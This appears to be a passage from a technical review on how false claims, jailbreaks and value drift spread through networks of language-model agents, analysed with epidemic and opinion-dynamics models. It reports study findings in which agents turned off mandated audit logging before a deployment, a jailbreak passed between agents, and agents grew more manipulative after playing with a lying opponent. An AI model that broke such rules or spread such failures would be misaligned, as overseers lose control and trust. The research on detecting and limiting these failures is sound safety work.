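With both links always open, the error grows by 12 percent per round. Opening one link at a time and switching every round makes the error shrink by 10 percent per round. Most of this improvement comes from halving the contact, because keeping both links open at half strength makes the error shrink by 9 percent.

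The small remaining gain comes from the routes the error can take. In a cycle that opens A–B and then B–C, an error can take two steps only by going from A to B to C, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Two permanent links at half strength allow six two-step routes, including four that return to the starting agent. Each has a probability of 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, for a total of 0.135.

If links change much faster than errors spread and fade, even this difference disappears. Valdano and colleagues show that the threshold then depends only on how often each link is open over the whole cycle. The average network is therefore a good approximation, as it is for fast-switching oscillators.

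Valdano and colleagues compared the threshold with simulations on six changing networks, including records of real contacts at a conference and in a school. The threshold predicted well the point at which infections began to persist. They also found that the estimate depends on the length of the contact record. In the school, it fluctuated with the daily variation in the number of contacts until the record was long enough. An operator who logs only the busiest hour of an agent network would probably overestimate how easily errors spread in it.

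### When changing the links helps an error

The table shows that slow alternation is worse than permanent links at half strength. If A–B stays open for ten rounds, the error has time to persist between A and B, because whenever one drops it, the other can pass it back. *Temporal interactions facilitate endemicity in the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic model* (Speidel, Klemm and colleagues, 2016) finds the same effect more generally for contacts that last a finite time: infections persist more easily on a changing network than on its static counterpart. The size of the effect depends on how much the order of the links matters. Alternation can therefore help or hinder the spread of an error, depending on how long each link lasts compared with how fast agents adopt and drop errors.

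*Understanding and Managing Propagation on Large Networks* (Prakash, 2012), a thesis that includes the full derivation of the threshold, shows that when links are two-way, a cycle of networks can't be worse than keeping the best-connected one in place all the time. This test is cautious, because an error that would spread on the best-connected network may still die out over the cycle. In one of Prakash's simulations, 100 people were all in contact with one another by day and formed a chain by night. The number of infected people kept rising and falling, but the infection eventually died out. A brief rise in the number of agents with an error is therefore weak evidence that the error will spread.

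Real agent networks rarely repeat an exact cycle. *Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (Sanatkar and colleagues, 2015) derives a threshold for networks that switch in an arbitrary order, using the fastest growth that any order could produce. With two-way links, that worst order repeats the best-connected network. *The Structure of Spreading on Temporal Networks* (2026) treats the timing as random and derives a threshold for random networks from how many links agents have and how the gaps between their contacts vary.

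One-way links remove the limit on the harm. Suppose A reads B in odd rounds and B reads A in even rounds, with β at 0.8 and δ still at 0.3. If only A ever read B, the error would die out, because B would drop it and could not get it back from A. The same would happen if only B ever read A. But alternating the two networks lets the error pass back and forth, and it grows by 21 percent per round. With permanent two-way links at half strength, it would grow by only 10 percent. Checking each round's network separately would miss this danger. It matters for AI agents because reading a shared store creates one-way links.

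#### Messages that outlast the link

An agent may keep a message in its context long after the link that delivered it has closed. The model in *Epidemic thresholds of infectious diseases on tie-decay networks* (Chen and Porter, 2022) could represent this. Each contact adds 1 to the strength of a link, which then fades until the next contact. The infection probability is proportional to this strength but stops increasing once the strength reaches 1. The largest eigenvalue of a product of matrices again determines the threshold.

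Suppose the links in the three-agent line alternate every round, but a link's strength only halves each round. A closed link then still has two thirds of its full effect, and the error grows by 5 percent per round instead of shrinking by 10 percent. A designer who closes a link to stop an error may therefore also have to remove the old messages from the receiving agent's context.

#### New partners and old ones

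The formula treats the states of neighboring agents as independent, so it ignores the possibility that an agent's partner already has the error because that agent passed it on. This omission matters especially for changing networks.

Suppose every agent has one partner per round, with β at 0.3 and δ at 0.1. The formula gives a growth factor of 1 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.2 per round, whether agents keep their partners or get new ones each round. But if the pairs never change, the error can't spread beyond the pair where it started. If a large group is fully reshuffled before every round, agents with the error at first almost always meet agents without it, so the number of agents with the error does initially grow by about 20 percent per round.

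The formula is therefore conservative, more so for lasting partners than for new ones. When agents have the same number of contacts per round, reshuffling those contacts can make errors spread much further. Reshuffling also made agents settle on a convention faster in most of Passaro and colleagues' naming games, probably for a similar reason, since lasting partners keep local differences from spreading in both cases.

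### How readily language-model agents drop errors

These examples assume that agents drop errors fairly quickly. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fitted β and δ to teams of language-model agents with fixed links, in which they had planted one false claim. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated or relied on it, but not if the agent mentioned it only to reject it.

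In the version of their model where each message is a separate chance to spread the claim, β ranged from 0.37 in decentralized teams to 0.92 in layered ones. Even at the highest δ, 0.025, an agent kept the error for 40 rounds on average, and in centralized teams δ was 0. By the end, the claim had reached 82 to 100 percent of the agents, depending on the layout.

With so little correction, changing the links can slow an error but will rarely stop it. If β is 0.37 in the three-agent line, the error dies out only if δ is above 0.52 when both links stay open, or above 0.24 when the links alternate every round. Alternation halves the correction the agents need, but they would still need about ten times as much as Xie and colleagues measured. This inference comes from fixed teams and assumes that β stays the same when the links change. That assumption would fail for Baumann and Starnini's agents,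 whose response to a post depended on how many contacts they had.

The layout also affects how often a single error makes the team's answer wrong. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 500 questions that a team had answered correctly and made one agent give a wrong answer. They started with every agent linked to every other and removed links at random until only a chain remained. The wrong answer had the largest effect in the fully connected team, and the chain reduced that effect by up to 19 percent.

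Other figures for "error amplification" are easy to misread as reproduction numbers. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four fixed team layouts in 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark.

| Layout | Messages between agents | Error amplification | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 1.0 | 46.6% |
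| Independent | None | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Everyone with everyone | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | Through a coordinator, plus some direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Centralized | Through a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The highest amplification figure belongs to agents that never exchange messages, so it can't describe an error spreading from one agent to another. A program joins these agents' outputs without checking them. The amplification figure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce. It didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.66). Teams whose agents communicated solved about as many tasks as a single agent. The results suggest that checking outputs before combining them is useful, but they don't show which network spreads errors fastest.

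### Enough links to be right, few enough to be safe

Removing links slows errors, but it also stops agents from comparing their answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a fixed network can be both accurate and safe. They follow a single false claim and place each agent in one of four states:

- Susceptible: the claim doesn't appear in the agent's current messages, and the agent has no correction in memory.
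- Exposed: the agent has received the claim but hasn't repeated it.
- Infectious: the agent states the claim as true, uses it or passes it on.
- Corrected: the agent rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

An exposed agent can adopt or reject the claim before passing it on. An infectious agent can later be corrected, and a susceptible agent can check the claim before receiving it. Corrected agents may lose the evidence and become susceptible again. Researchers can read all these states from message logs instead of guessing what an agent believes.

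If all agents behave alike, the reproduction number is

R = q × τ × ρ(A)

where τ is the average number of times an infectious agent exposes each neighbor to the claim before it is corrected, and ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. If every agent has k links, ρ(A) is simply k. The remaining factor, q, is the probability that an exposure leads to adoption. It is the share of agents with no correction in memory, multiplied by the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim instead of rejecting it.

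Suppose half the agents already have the correction and the others adopt the claim two thirds of the time, so q is 1/3. If each agent has 16 links and τ is 0.12, an infectious agent causes 1.92 exposures on average. A third of these lead to adoption, so R is 0.64 and the error tends to die out. Checking claims in advance and rejecting them on arrival both reduce q, while correcting infectious agents sooner reduces τ.

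#### The range of safe networks

For accuracy, Niu and colleagues use a majority vote in which each agent combines its own answer with one from each neighbor. If each answer is independently right 65 percent of the time, an agent needs 17 answers, its own and those of 16 neighbors, to be right at least 90 percent of the time. In a group of 32 agents with τ at 0.12, the results vary widely with q.

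| Probability of adoption, q | Links per agent that meet both goals |
|---|---|
| 1/6 | 16 or more |
| 1/3 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | None |

When q is 2/3, an agent with 16 links has an R of 1.28, so every network that is accurate enough lets errors spread. Giving some agents more links than others doesn't help. Niu and colleagues prove that ρ(A) is at least the smallest number of links any agent has, so if all agents need at least 16, each has exactly 16 in the safest network. Hubs raise ρ(A) well above the average number of links. For example, a hub linked to 16 agents that have no other links has a ρ(A) of 4, although the agents average fewer than two links.

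The calculation overestimates accuracy because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Seventeen answers may therefore provide only as much information as a much smaller number of independent answers, as Liu and colleagues' effective sample size shows. The agents would need more links to reach the same accuracy, which would narrow the safe range or eliminate it.

#### A limit on what each agent sends

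The conflict arises because each new link adds more exposure. Niu and colleagues also consider agents with a fixed sending budget, which they divide among their recipients. If an infectious agent causes b exposures in total, the reproduction number is

R = q × b

regardless of how many links the agents have or how they are arranged. With b at 1.8 and q at 1/3, R is 0.6 whether each agent has 8 recipients or 30. Adding recipients weakens each link by just enough to cancel the effect.

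A changing network could impose such a budget by letting each agent message only a few others per round and rotating which ones. This is an inference with two weaknesses. The accuracy calculation assumes that an agent gets an answer from every neighbor, so agents with rotating partners would have to remember answers from earlier rounds. Rotation also keeps bringing agents that have an error into contact with agents that don't, and the formula for R doesn't account for this because it treats all exposures alike.

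In simulations of 32 agents, R did not fully predict how often errors spread. Niu and colleagues ran each setting 500 times and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents repeated the claim. When each link had a fixed strength and q was 1/3, raising the number of links from 16 to 30 increased R from 0.64 to 1.20 and the share of runs with an outbreak from 4.6 to 19.6 percent. Some errors therefore spread when R was below 1, and most failed to spread when it was slightly above 1. With a fixed budget and q at 2/3, R stayed at 1.2, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 16 to 28 percent depending on the number of links.

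#### A small test with Grok

Language-model agents can pass failures to one another even when their partners are random. In *Agent Smith* (2024), an early example cited by Niu and colleagues, a jailbreak (an input that makes a model ignore its restrictions) spread among agents that met in random pairs.

Niu and colleagues ran their own experiment with six copies of grok-4.3 on fixed networks. The agents answered 36 made-up questions with two possible answers. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and one agent spread a false answer with a stated reliability of 0.80. The other agents decided only once, when they first received the false answer.

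| Links per agent | Neighbors that adopted the error at once | Share of the other five agents eventually reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The last column covers only the 12 questions for which the experiment continued until the error stopped spreading. On every network, a third of the neighbors that received the false answer adopted it immediately. More links therefore spread the error by exposing more agents to it, without making any of them more likely to adopt it.

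The design largely determined these numbers. In all 420 decisions, the model trusted whichever source had the higher stated reliability and answered that it was unsure when the ratings were equal. Only the two agents with sources rated 0.74 and 0.78 could accept the false answer. Each agent took a turn starting the error, so on average 1.67 of the other five agents, or 33 percent, could adopt it, and the spread stopped at exactly that level. The experiment shows that the model followed a clear rule, but not how readily agents believe errors when nobody tells them how reliable a message is.

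### Cutting links to agents in error

So far, the links have changed without regard to who has the error. Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius (2006), in *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network*, studied what happens when healthy individuals avoid infected ones. In terms of agents, their model applies these rules in every round:

- On each link between an agent with the error and one without it, the error spreads with probability p.
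- An agent with the error drops it with probability r.
- On each link between an agent with the error and one without it, the healthy agent cuts the link with probability w and links to a random healthy agent instead.

Rewiring keeps the total number of links the same. The review *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023) points out that rewiring doesn't itself change the number of infected individuals, so a model has to track the links as well as that number.

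An agent that has just picked up the error starts with k links on average, and after t rounds it has about k × e^(−wt) left. If it keeps the error for 1/r rounds, it passes it on pk(1 − e^(−w/r))/w times in total. Setting this to 1 gives the threshold that p must exceed for the error to spread:

p* = w / (k(1 − e^(−w/r)))

With k = 4 and r = 0.2, the threshold without rewiring is r/k = 0.05. If healthy agents cut links with probability w = 0.4, the threshold rises to about 0.116, so the error has to be more than twice as contagious to spread.

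This formula assumes that every error lasts exactly 1/r rounds, which is five rounds here. In the model, agents have the same chance of dropping the error in every round, so some drop it much sooner and others much later. Gross and colleagues' more detailed equations for the whole network give a threshold of (r + w)/k, or 0.15. The two formulas nearly agree when w is much larger than r, as in most of the simulations with rewiring.

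#### Why a widespread error can survive

Cutting links protects agents well against a new error, but less well against one that is already common. Healthy agents that leave infected partners link to one another and form a dense cluster with many hubs, where the error can spread quickly if it gets in. Agents that recover also bring their remaining links to infected partners into the healthy group.

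As a result, two stable outcomes can exist under the same conditions. The error dies out if few agents have it and persists if many do. With the numbers above, this happens only when p is between about 0.149 and 0.150, which is too narrow a range to matter. The range becomes much wider if agents keep errors for longer.

Suppose r is 0.02 instead of 0.2, so an error lasts 50 rounds on average, while k and w stay the same. The threshold for a new error is then 0.105. If p is 0.08, an error that only a few agents have dies out, but according to the equations of Gross and colleagues, an already widespread error can persist in about 90 percent of the agents. Since the agents Xie and colleagues measured dropped errors at about this rate or more slowly, the wider range is probably more relevant to language models.

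Rewiring is therefore much more useful early on. To remove an error that is already widespread, the designer has to reduce p further, or make agents correct themselves faster, than would have been needed to keep it out. In the simulations by Gross and colleagues, faster rewiring hardly reduced the number of infected individuals once the infection was established.

Fast rewiring can also make the number of infected individuals rise and fall in cycles, though only in a small range of conditions. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), another review, reports that later variants of the model behave in broadly the same way, including one in which individuals replace an infected partner with a random one that may also be infected.

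All these benefits depend on agents knowing which of their partners have the error. If they rewire without regard to who has it, the links become random and infected agents don't end up isolated. People can sometimes see that a contact is sick, but a false claim can look just like a true one, so agents would need another sign of who is wrong, such as the trust scores some defenses use. If agreeing with the majority raised an agent's score, a widespread error could lead agents to cut their links to the few that could correct it.

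## Do agents' values drift as they talk, and does the network matter?

A group's values may drift through many small, reasonable changes, with no false claim for an agent to check and reject. Suppose ten agents that approve expenses start out asking a human about anything above $100. In each round, one of them gives a sensible reason to raise the limit by a dollar. After 100 rounds, the limit is $200.

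Even for a single decision, it can be hard to trace a violation to one message. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) had agents exchange maintenance and test reports before a simulated software deployment. A rule required audit logging to stay on, but agents turned it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. In 61 percent of the 485 violations analyzed, several messages were each enough on their own to support the violation. When the agents decided again without the most important of these messages, they still broke the rule 93 percent of the time.

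### A small bias in every round

The simplest model of drift adds a bias to the averaging rule:

x(t+1) = W(t) x(t) + b

Here b lists each agent's bias bᵢ, the amount by which agent i shifts its view in every round beyond what averaging explains. Suppose the links are fixed and the agents would reach consensus without the biases. Each agent then has an influence weight πᵢ, which is its share in the value they would settle on. These weights add up to 1, and averaging leaves the weighted average of the views, Σ πᵢxᵢ, unchanged. Only the biases can move it, so in each round it moves by

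π₁b₁ + π₂b₂ + … + πₙbₙ

The averaging also keeps the agents close together, so someone who tracks only their disagreement won't notice the drift.

The table applies this to ten agents. In the star, nine agents are linked only to a hub. Each agent gives equal weight to itself and to each neighbor, so its influence is again proportional to its number of links plus one.

| Agents with a bias of 0.1 | Their influence | Drift per round | Drift in 100 rounds |
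|---|---|---|---|
| An outer agent in the star | 7% | 0.007 | 0.7 |
| One of ten equally influential agents | 10% | 0.01 | 1 |
| The hub of the star | 36% | 0.036 | 3.6 |
| One agent with half the influence | 50% | 0.05 | 5 |
| All ten agents, on any network | 100% | 0.1 | 10 |

The last row doesn't depend on the network because each agent's weights add up to 1. If all views are 0.1 higher, every average of them is also 0.1 higher. A bias that all agents share therefore moves the group by the same amount whether the links are fixed, changing or absent.

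Random errors cause much less drift if they are independent. If ten equally influential agents each make an error of typical size 0.1 every round, in no particular direction, their average typically ends up only about 0.3 from where it started after 100 rounds.

Parks and Alharthi calculate how much averaging still helps agents that share some of their errors. If the errors of k agents have variance σ² and correlation ρ, their average has an error with variance

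σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

With four agents and a ρ of 0.5, averaging reduces the typical error by only about a fifth, compared with half when ρ is 0. If ρ is 1, averaging doesn't help at all. Parks and Alharthi also consider weights that change from round to round to favor more reliable agents. This reduces the agents' individual errors but not the error they share.

### How changing links shift influence

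When links change, the influence weights change too. An agent's weight at a given moment is its current view's share of the group's eventual view, so it depends on who listens to the agent from then on.

Suppose A moves halfway to B's view in odd rounds, and B moves halfway to A's view in even rounds. A's weight in the view they eventually share is 1/3 before an odd round, because A is about to move toward B, and 2/3 before an even round, because B is about to move toward A. If A adds a bias of 0.1 to its own view at the end of an odd round, the shared view moves by 0.067, compared with 0.033 if A adds it at the end of an even round.

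Rotating an influential role can limit the effect of one agent's bias. For example, a coordinator might hold half the influence in a group of ten, with the others sharing the rest equally. If the only biased agent coordinates for all 100 rounds, the group moves by 5. If each agent coordinates for ten rounds, the group moves by about 0.05 per round during the biased agent's turn and about 0.006 per round otherwise, for a total of about 1. Equal influence throughout would give the same total. However, rotation doesn't reduce a bias that all the agents share, and it can greatly delay agreement among averaging agents.

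In a very small experiment with real models, influence followed the direction of the links. *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (2026) ran two identical copies of GPT-2, an early language model, for 200 rounds. At the lower of two randomness settings, when only one copy read the other's messages, that copy began to produce a kind of output that was rare when the copies ran separately. Reversing the link made the other copy change instead. Averaging the two copies' behavior can't explain the new output, because the copy that sent the messages hardly produced it.

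### How values pass from agent to agent

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how strongly agents respond to one another's values. They took 56 values, such as equality and national security, from a psychological questionnaire and wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 (complete rejection of the value) to 10 (full endorsement).

To perturb an agent, they added answers from other agents to its context. An optimized prompt had told those agents to strongly favor or reject the value. *ValueFlow* then uses two measures:

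- β-susceptibility describes a single agent that reads five answers. It is the slope of the line relating the agent's score to the average score of those answers. If β is 0.5, raising that average by 2 points raises the agent's score by 1.
- System susceptibility describes a whole network. It is the change in the final agents' scores divided by the size of the push given to one agent at the start.

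Averaged over all 56 values, β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. β varied more between values than between models. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns but averaged 0.45 for values about the welfare of others. Most of the effect came from what the other agents valued. In a test with ten values, agents that sounded confident but promoted no value shifted the answers about a third as much.

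A slope below 1 limits drift. If each agent's score is β times the group average plus a constant, a single push fades by a factor of β per round. A bias that all agents add in every round shifts the group by a total of

bias / (1 − β)

With a bias of 0.1, the total drift is 0.2 if β is 0.5 and 1 if β is 0.9. If β is 1, the drift continues until the scores reach the end of the scale, as in the simple model. These results are inferred by extending single-step measurements to many rounds, but a test in *ValueFlow* is consistent with them. Liu, Liu and Shen shifted the values of all five agents in the first layer of a network in which each layer read the previous layer's answers. The shift persisted through later layers for a value with a β of 0.98 and faded quickly for one with a β of 0.28.

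The layout of the network also mattered. When the push affected one agent, the final answers moved by 21 percent of that agent's own shift in a mesh, 16 percent in a chain, 13 percent in a star and 11 percent in a tree. A push had more effect if it reached more of the final agents or started at a central agent. It had less effect on agents that also read many unaffected answers, because those answers diluted it. The effect was about twice as large in a mesh as in a tree, similar to the difference between the most and least susceptible models.

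A bias can also pass through a team of agents almost undiminished. In a writing task, one agent planned an opinion piece, another drafted it and a third revised it. Only the planner's prompt included an instruction to value detachment. On a scale from 1 to 7, the outline and the draft both scored 7 for detachment, and the final text scored 6.89. Without that instruction, all three texts scored 3. The agents' roles partly explain this, since the drafter worked from the outline and the reviser was told not to add claims.

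### Misalignment contagion in games

Agents may also pick up unwanted values from badly behaved partners. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) studied this in more than 3,500 three-player social dilemmas, games in which a player can gain by betraying others but all do better if everyone cooperates. Over five rounds, the players chatted and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent.

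Chang and colleagues asked an agent with a default prompt yes-or-no questions about twelve traits before and after each game. In some games, its two opponents had the same prompt. In mixed games, one opponent was told to value the well-being of others and the second was told to win by any means, including lies. The table shows the change in the agent's Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others, which is scored from 0 to 1. The last two columns are for the mixed games.

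| Model | Default opponents | Mixed opponents | System prompt repeated every turn | System prompt and trait statements repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.45 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Only the difference between the first two columns can reflect contagion from the malicious player. That difference accounts for most of Llama's shift, but DeepSeek shifted more than half as much without a malicious player as with one, so playing the game probably changed its answers. The other two models hardly responded to the malicious player on this trait.

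In these games, repeating the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of an agent's context, often made the drift worse, even though models tend to give these instructions less attention as a conversation grows. Chang and colleagues explain that a model's cooperative tendencies come from its training and aren't in the prompt, so repeating the prompt doesn't reinforce them. The wording probably matters too, because the default prompt began "You are a competitive game player" and each repetition repeated the cue to compete. No condition tested this by repeating a prompt without that line.

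Chang and colleagues had more success when, before the game, they also repeated statements that matched the agent's traits, such as one about treating people with kindness. But these statements came from the same collection as the questions used to measure the traits, so part of the improvement may come from agents repeating what they had just read.

### What happens without discussion

Answers can also change when agents don't talk to anyone. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte tested this in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), using groups of ten agents with different views on subsidies for electric cars. Over 20 rounds, some groups discussed the issue while others only answered the same survey repeatedly. In both cases, the agents kept a record of their own earlier answers.

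On a scale from −1 to 1, the agents' views started with a standard deviation of 0.47. Among Claude Opus 5 agents, the standard deviation fell to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it, so these agents didn't need discussion to converge. Among GPT-4.1 agents, it fell to 0.34 with discussion but rose to 0.60 without it.

The results changed when the prompts gave agents firm positions for or against the subsidies. Without discussion, every agent in all five models stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, the GPT-4.1 agents still kept their sides, but only 60 percent of the Claude Opus 5 agents did, and the Claude agents' average shift rose from 0.26 to 0.51. The groups without discussion didn't write statements, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of reading messages from that of writing them.

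Survey wording can also create a false impression of drift. Brockers and colleagues found that on some topics, agents running DolphinMixtral moved toward agreeing with both a statement and its opposite. Researchers can detect this by asking agents about both the statement and its opposite.

A missing control may explain why studies of stubborn agents seem to disagree. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five agents with fixed extreme views in a group of 104. In a simulated election, the group's average moved toward them by 2.8 to 2.9 points on a seven-point scale (about 47 percent of the scale) for three models and by 0.9 points (about 15 percent) for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Dhayalkar found that making up to 10 percent of agents stubborn moved the final average by at most 15 percent of the scale. But Chen, Xie and colleagues compared each group with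 its own starting point, so their figures include any drift that would have happened without the extremists, whereas Dhayalkar compared final averages across groups with different shares of stubborn agents.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) claims much more broadly that safety inevitably declines in isolated groups of agents that keep evolving through their own interactions. It offers a theoretical argument and examples from Moltbook. The examples are weak evidence, since people run the agents there and the agents seem to influence one another little. In the simple model, values can drift in either direction, depending on the agents' biases. In the games, Qwen's answers became less Machiavellian even with a malicious opponent, although those agents played only five rounds.

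### The comparison that is missing

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that deployed groups need good behavior that lasts as their members and links change. The experiments on values described here don't test this for changing links. They vary the model, the persona or a fixed network layout. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues did let agents choose whom to hear in one condition, which can keep opposing camps apart. But those choices depended on the agents' views, so the effect of changing links can't be separated from the effect of those views.

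A direct test would start several runs from identical copies of the same agents, with the same biased agent in each:

- In one run, the agents would answer questions without exchanging messages.
- In another, they would have fixed two-way links.
- In a third, the links would change every round, but each agent would keep the same number of links and receive the same number of messages.
- In a fourth, the links would change in the same way but only every ten rounds.

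Researchers could test copies of the agents outside the runs, as Alisch and colleagues did. Repeating all four runs without the biased agent would show how much drift that agent caused.

If agents gave equal weight to themselves and each neighbor, the three runs with messages should drift by the same amount, because each agent's influence depends only on its number of links. A clear difference between the runs would suggest that something missing from the averaging model, such as memories of particular partners, affects drift. A further run could change which agent is the hub. With ten agents and a bias of 0.1, the model predicts a drift of 0.2 over 20 rounds if all agents have equal influence, and 1 if the biased agent has half the total influence throughout.

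## What happens when agents choose their own partners?

When agents choose their own partners, their views and behavior help determine whom they hear next. They may look for partners who already agree with them or who have treated them well. Mathematicians and physicists have studied both kinds of choice in simple agents. In several experiments, the links between language-model agents also changed while they interacted, so this section relies less on inference from fixed networks.

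### Listening only to similar views

In a model that Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published in 2002, each agent hears only those agents whose views are close to its own. It then moves to the average of the views it hears, including its own:

xᵢ(t+1) = average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)| ≤ ε

Researchers call the limit, ε, bounded confidence. Suppose six agents score the severity of a software fault, starting at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with an ε of 1. At first, each agent hears only from agents one point away, so the links form a chain connecting all six.

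| After round | Scores of the six agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.13, 1.44, 2.10, 2.90, 3.56, 3.87 |
| 5 | 1.56, 1.56, 1.89, 3.11, 3.44, 3.44 |
| 6 | 1.67, 1.67, 1.67, 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 |

In round five, the third agent hears two agents with lower scores but only one with a higher score, so it moves down from 2.10 to 1.89. The fourth agent moves up by the same amount. They are now more than 1 apart, so the last link between the two halves breaks and the group never agrees. With five agents, starting at scores from 0 to 4, the same rule brings everyone to 2 after six rounds. A network that connects everyone at the start may therefore fail to reach consensus if its links depend on the agents' views.

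Distance is the same in both directions, so these links are always two-way. The theorem by Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis on balanced influence then guarantees that each agent's view settles on a value, though different agents may settle on different values.

Language model agents can end up with more extreme views than anyone in the group held at the start, which can't happen when agents simply average each other's opinions. In an early experiment, *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), ChatGPT agents were more likely to talk to agents with similar opinions, and they shifted toward extreme positions.

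### Changing one's opinion or one's partner

Bounded confidence ties the links directly to the views. Holme and Newman (2006), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, instead let agents respond to their neighbors in two ways and varied how often they used each. Their simulation repeats these steps:

1. Pick an agent at random.
2. With probability φ, move one of its links to a random agent that shares its opinion.
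3. Otherwise, the agent adopts the opinion of a random neighbor.

The process ends when no link connects agents that disagree. Holme and Newman call this consensus, although separate groups may hold different opinions.

The simulation had 3,200 agents with four links each on average, and it started with 320 opinions, about ten agents per opinion. If φ is 1, agents never change their opinions, so the network breaks into groups of about ten. If φ is 0, the links never change, and each connected part of the network ends up with a single opinion. In a random network with this many links, one such part contains about 98 percent of the agents.

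One large like-minded community forms when φ is below about 0.458, and only small groups remain when it is higher. Holme and Newman found this threshold through simulations, not a proof, and it changes with the average number of links and the number of agents per opinion.

Frequent rewiring preserves so many opinions because it removes disagreements before they can change an agent's opinion. Suppose an agent agrees with three of its four neighbors. If it moves its link away from the fourth, it has no disagreements left and no opinion has spread. If it adopts the fourth neighbor's opinion instead, it now disagrees with the other three, and the new opinion may spread to them.

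The number of disagreements between connected agents can't be used to distinguish consensus from a split, because it falls to zero in both cases. It does so sooner when the network splits. If agents only change partners, the time needed grows with the logarithm of the number of agents, whereas if they only change opinions, it grows in proportion to that number.

The outcome also depends on how agents find new partners. *A multi-opinion evolving voter model with infinitely many phase transitions* (2013) shows that a different rewiring rule produces a different kind of transition. In *Language dynamics within adaptive networks* (Charalambous, Sánchez and Toral, 2023), speakers who dislike the language used on a link can move the link to a neighbor of their current partner. Small networks tended to split into two language communities, but in large enough networks one language usually died out.

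### Groups that never settle

Agents that choose partners based on their views may also keep changing their views forever. Suppose A always holds 0 and C always holds 12. At each step, B moves halfway to A's view if its own view is above 6, and halfway to C's view otherwise. B is like a reviewer that always consults the side it disagrees with more. If B starts at 8, it alternates between 8 and 4. From any other starting point between 0 and 12, it approaches the same cycle.

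If listening were mutual, so that both agents in an exchange moved to their average, the group would settle. With B starting at 8, A and B would end at 6.5 and C at 7. They would stop there because B would keep listening to A, which already agrees with it.

Chazelle proved in *Diffusive influence systems* (2015) that this pattern holds generally for agents that average the views they hear and whose links depend on the views in the group. If all links stay two-way, the views converge to fixed values. If links can be one-way, the views almost always settle into a repeating cycle, which may be a single fixed state. Even a few agents can behave chaotically, or carry out any computation a computer can, but only with very precisely tuned rules. Small random perturbations almost always destroy this behavior.

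The proof applies to changing links, but language models don't average exactly, and their replies vary randomly. If a group of such agents keeps changing its views, a cycle with some noise is therefore a more likely explanation than chaos.

### Whom language models choose

Language-model agents tend to form networks of similar agents. In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), thousands of simulated agents formed their own social ties, discussed politics, and became polarized. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), agents chose partners as the network grew. Differences in politics and religion split the network most, while differences in age and gender changed it more gradually.

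The choice of model matters too. In *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (2026), Gu, Luo and colleagues used about 1,000 agents to simulate real users of X or Bluesky, starting with those users' posts and links. In each of 2,000 steps, a randomly chosen agent read some posts and wrote its own. With probability p, it then stopped following one agent and followed another, usually one of five random candidates, so the total number of links stayed the same.

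Gu and colleagues gave five models the same choices about whom to drop and whom to add. Any two models agreed on both only about 30 percent of the time. They agreed on whom to drop 58 to 74 percent of the time, and on whom to add about 50 percent of the time. With five candidates, random choices would agree on whom to add 20 percent of the time, so the models share some preferences, but switching to a different model would still change many of the links.

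In a separate simulation about COVID-19 vaccines, ChatGPT agents split into opposing clusters, while Gemini agents moved toward agreement. Gemini often wrote neutral or favorable posts even when prompted to oppose vaccines, so this agreement is weak evidence about the effect of the links.

#### Why more rewiring can reduce division

Raising p made the network's modularity fall faster. Modularity measures how much more often links stay within clusters than they would by chance, so the clusters were becoming less separate. Holme and Newman's model suggests instead that frequent rewiring divides a network.

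The two results probably differ because the agents started in different kinds of networks and had different choices of partner. Gu and colleagues began with real networks that had strong clusters. A random candidate, even a like-minded one, usually came from outside the agent's cluster, so following it connected two clusters. Holme and Newman's model starts with random links, and every new link goes to an agent with the same opinion.

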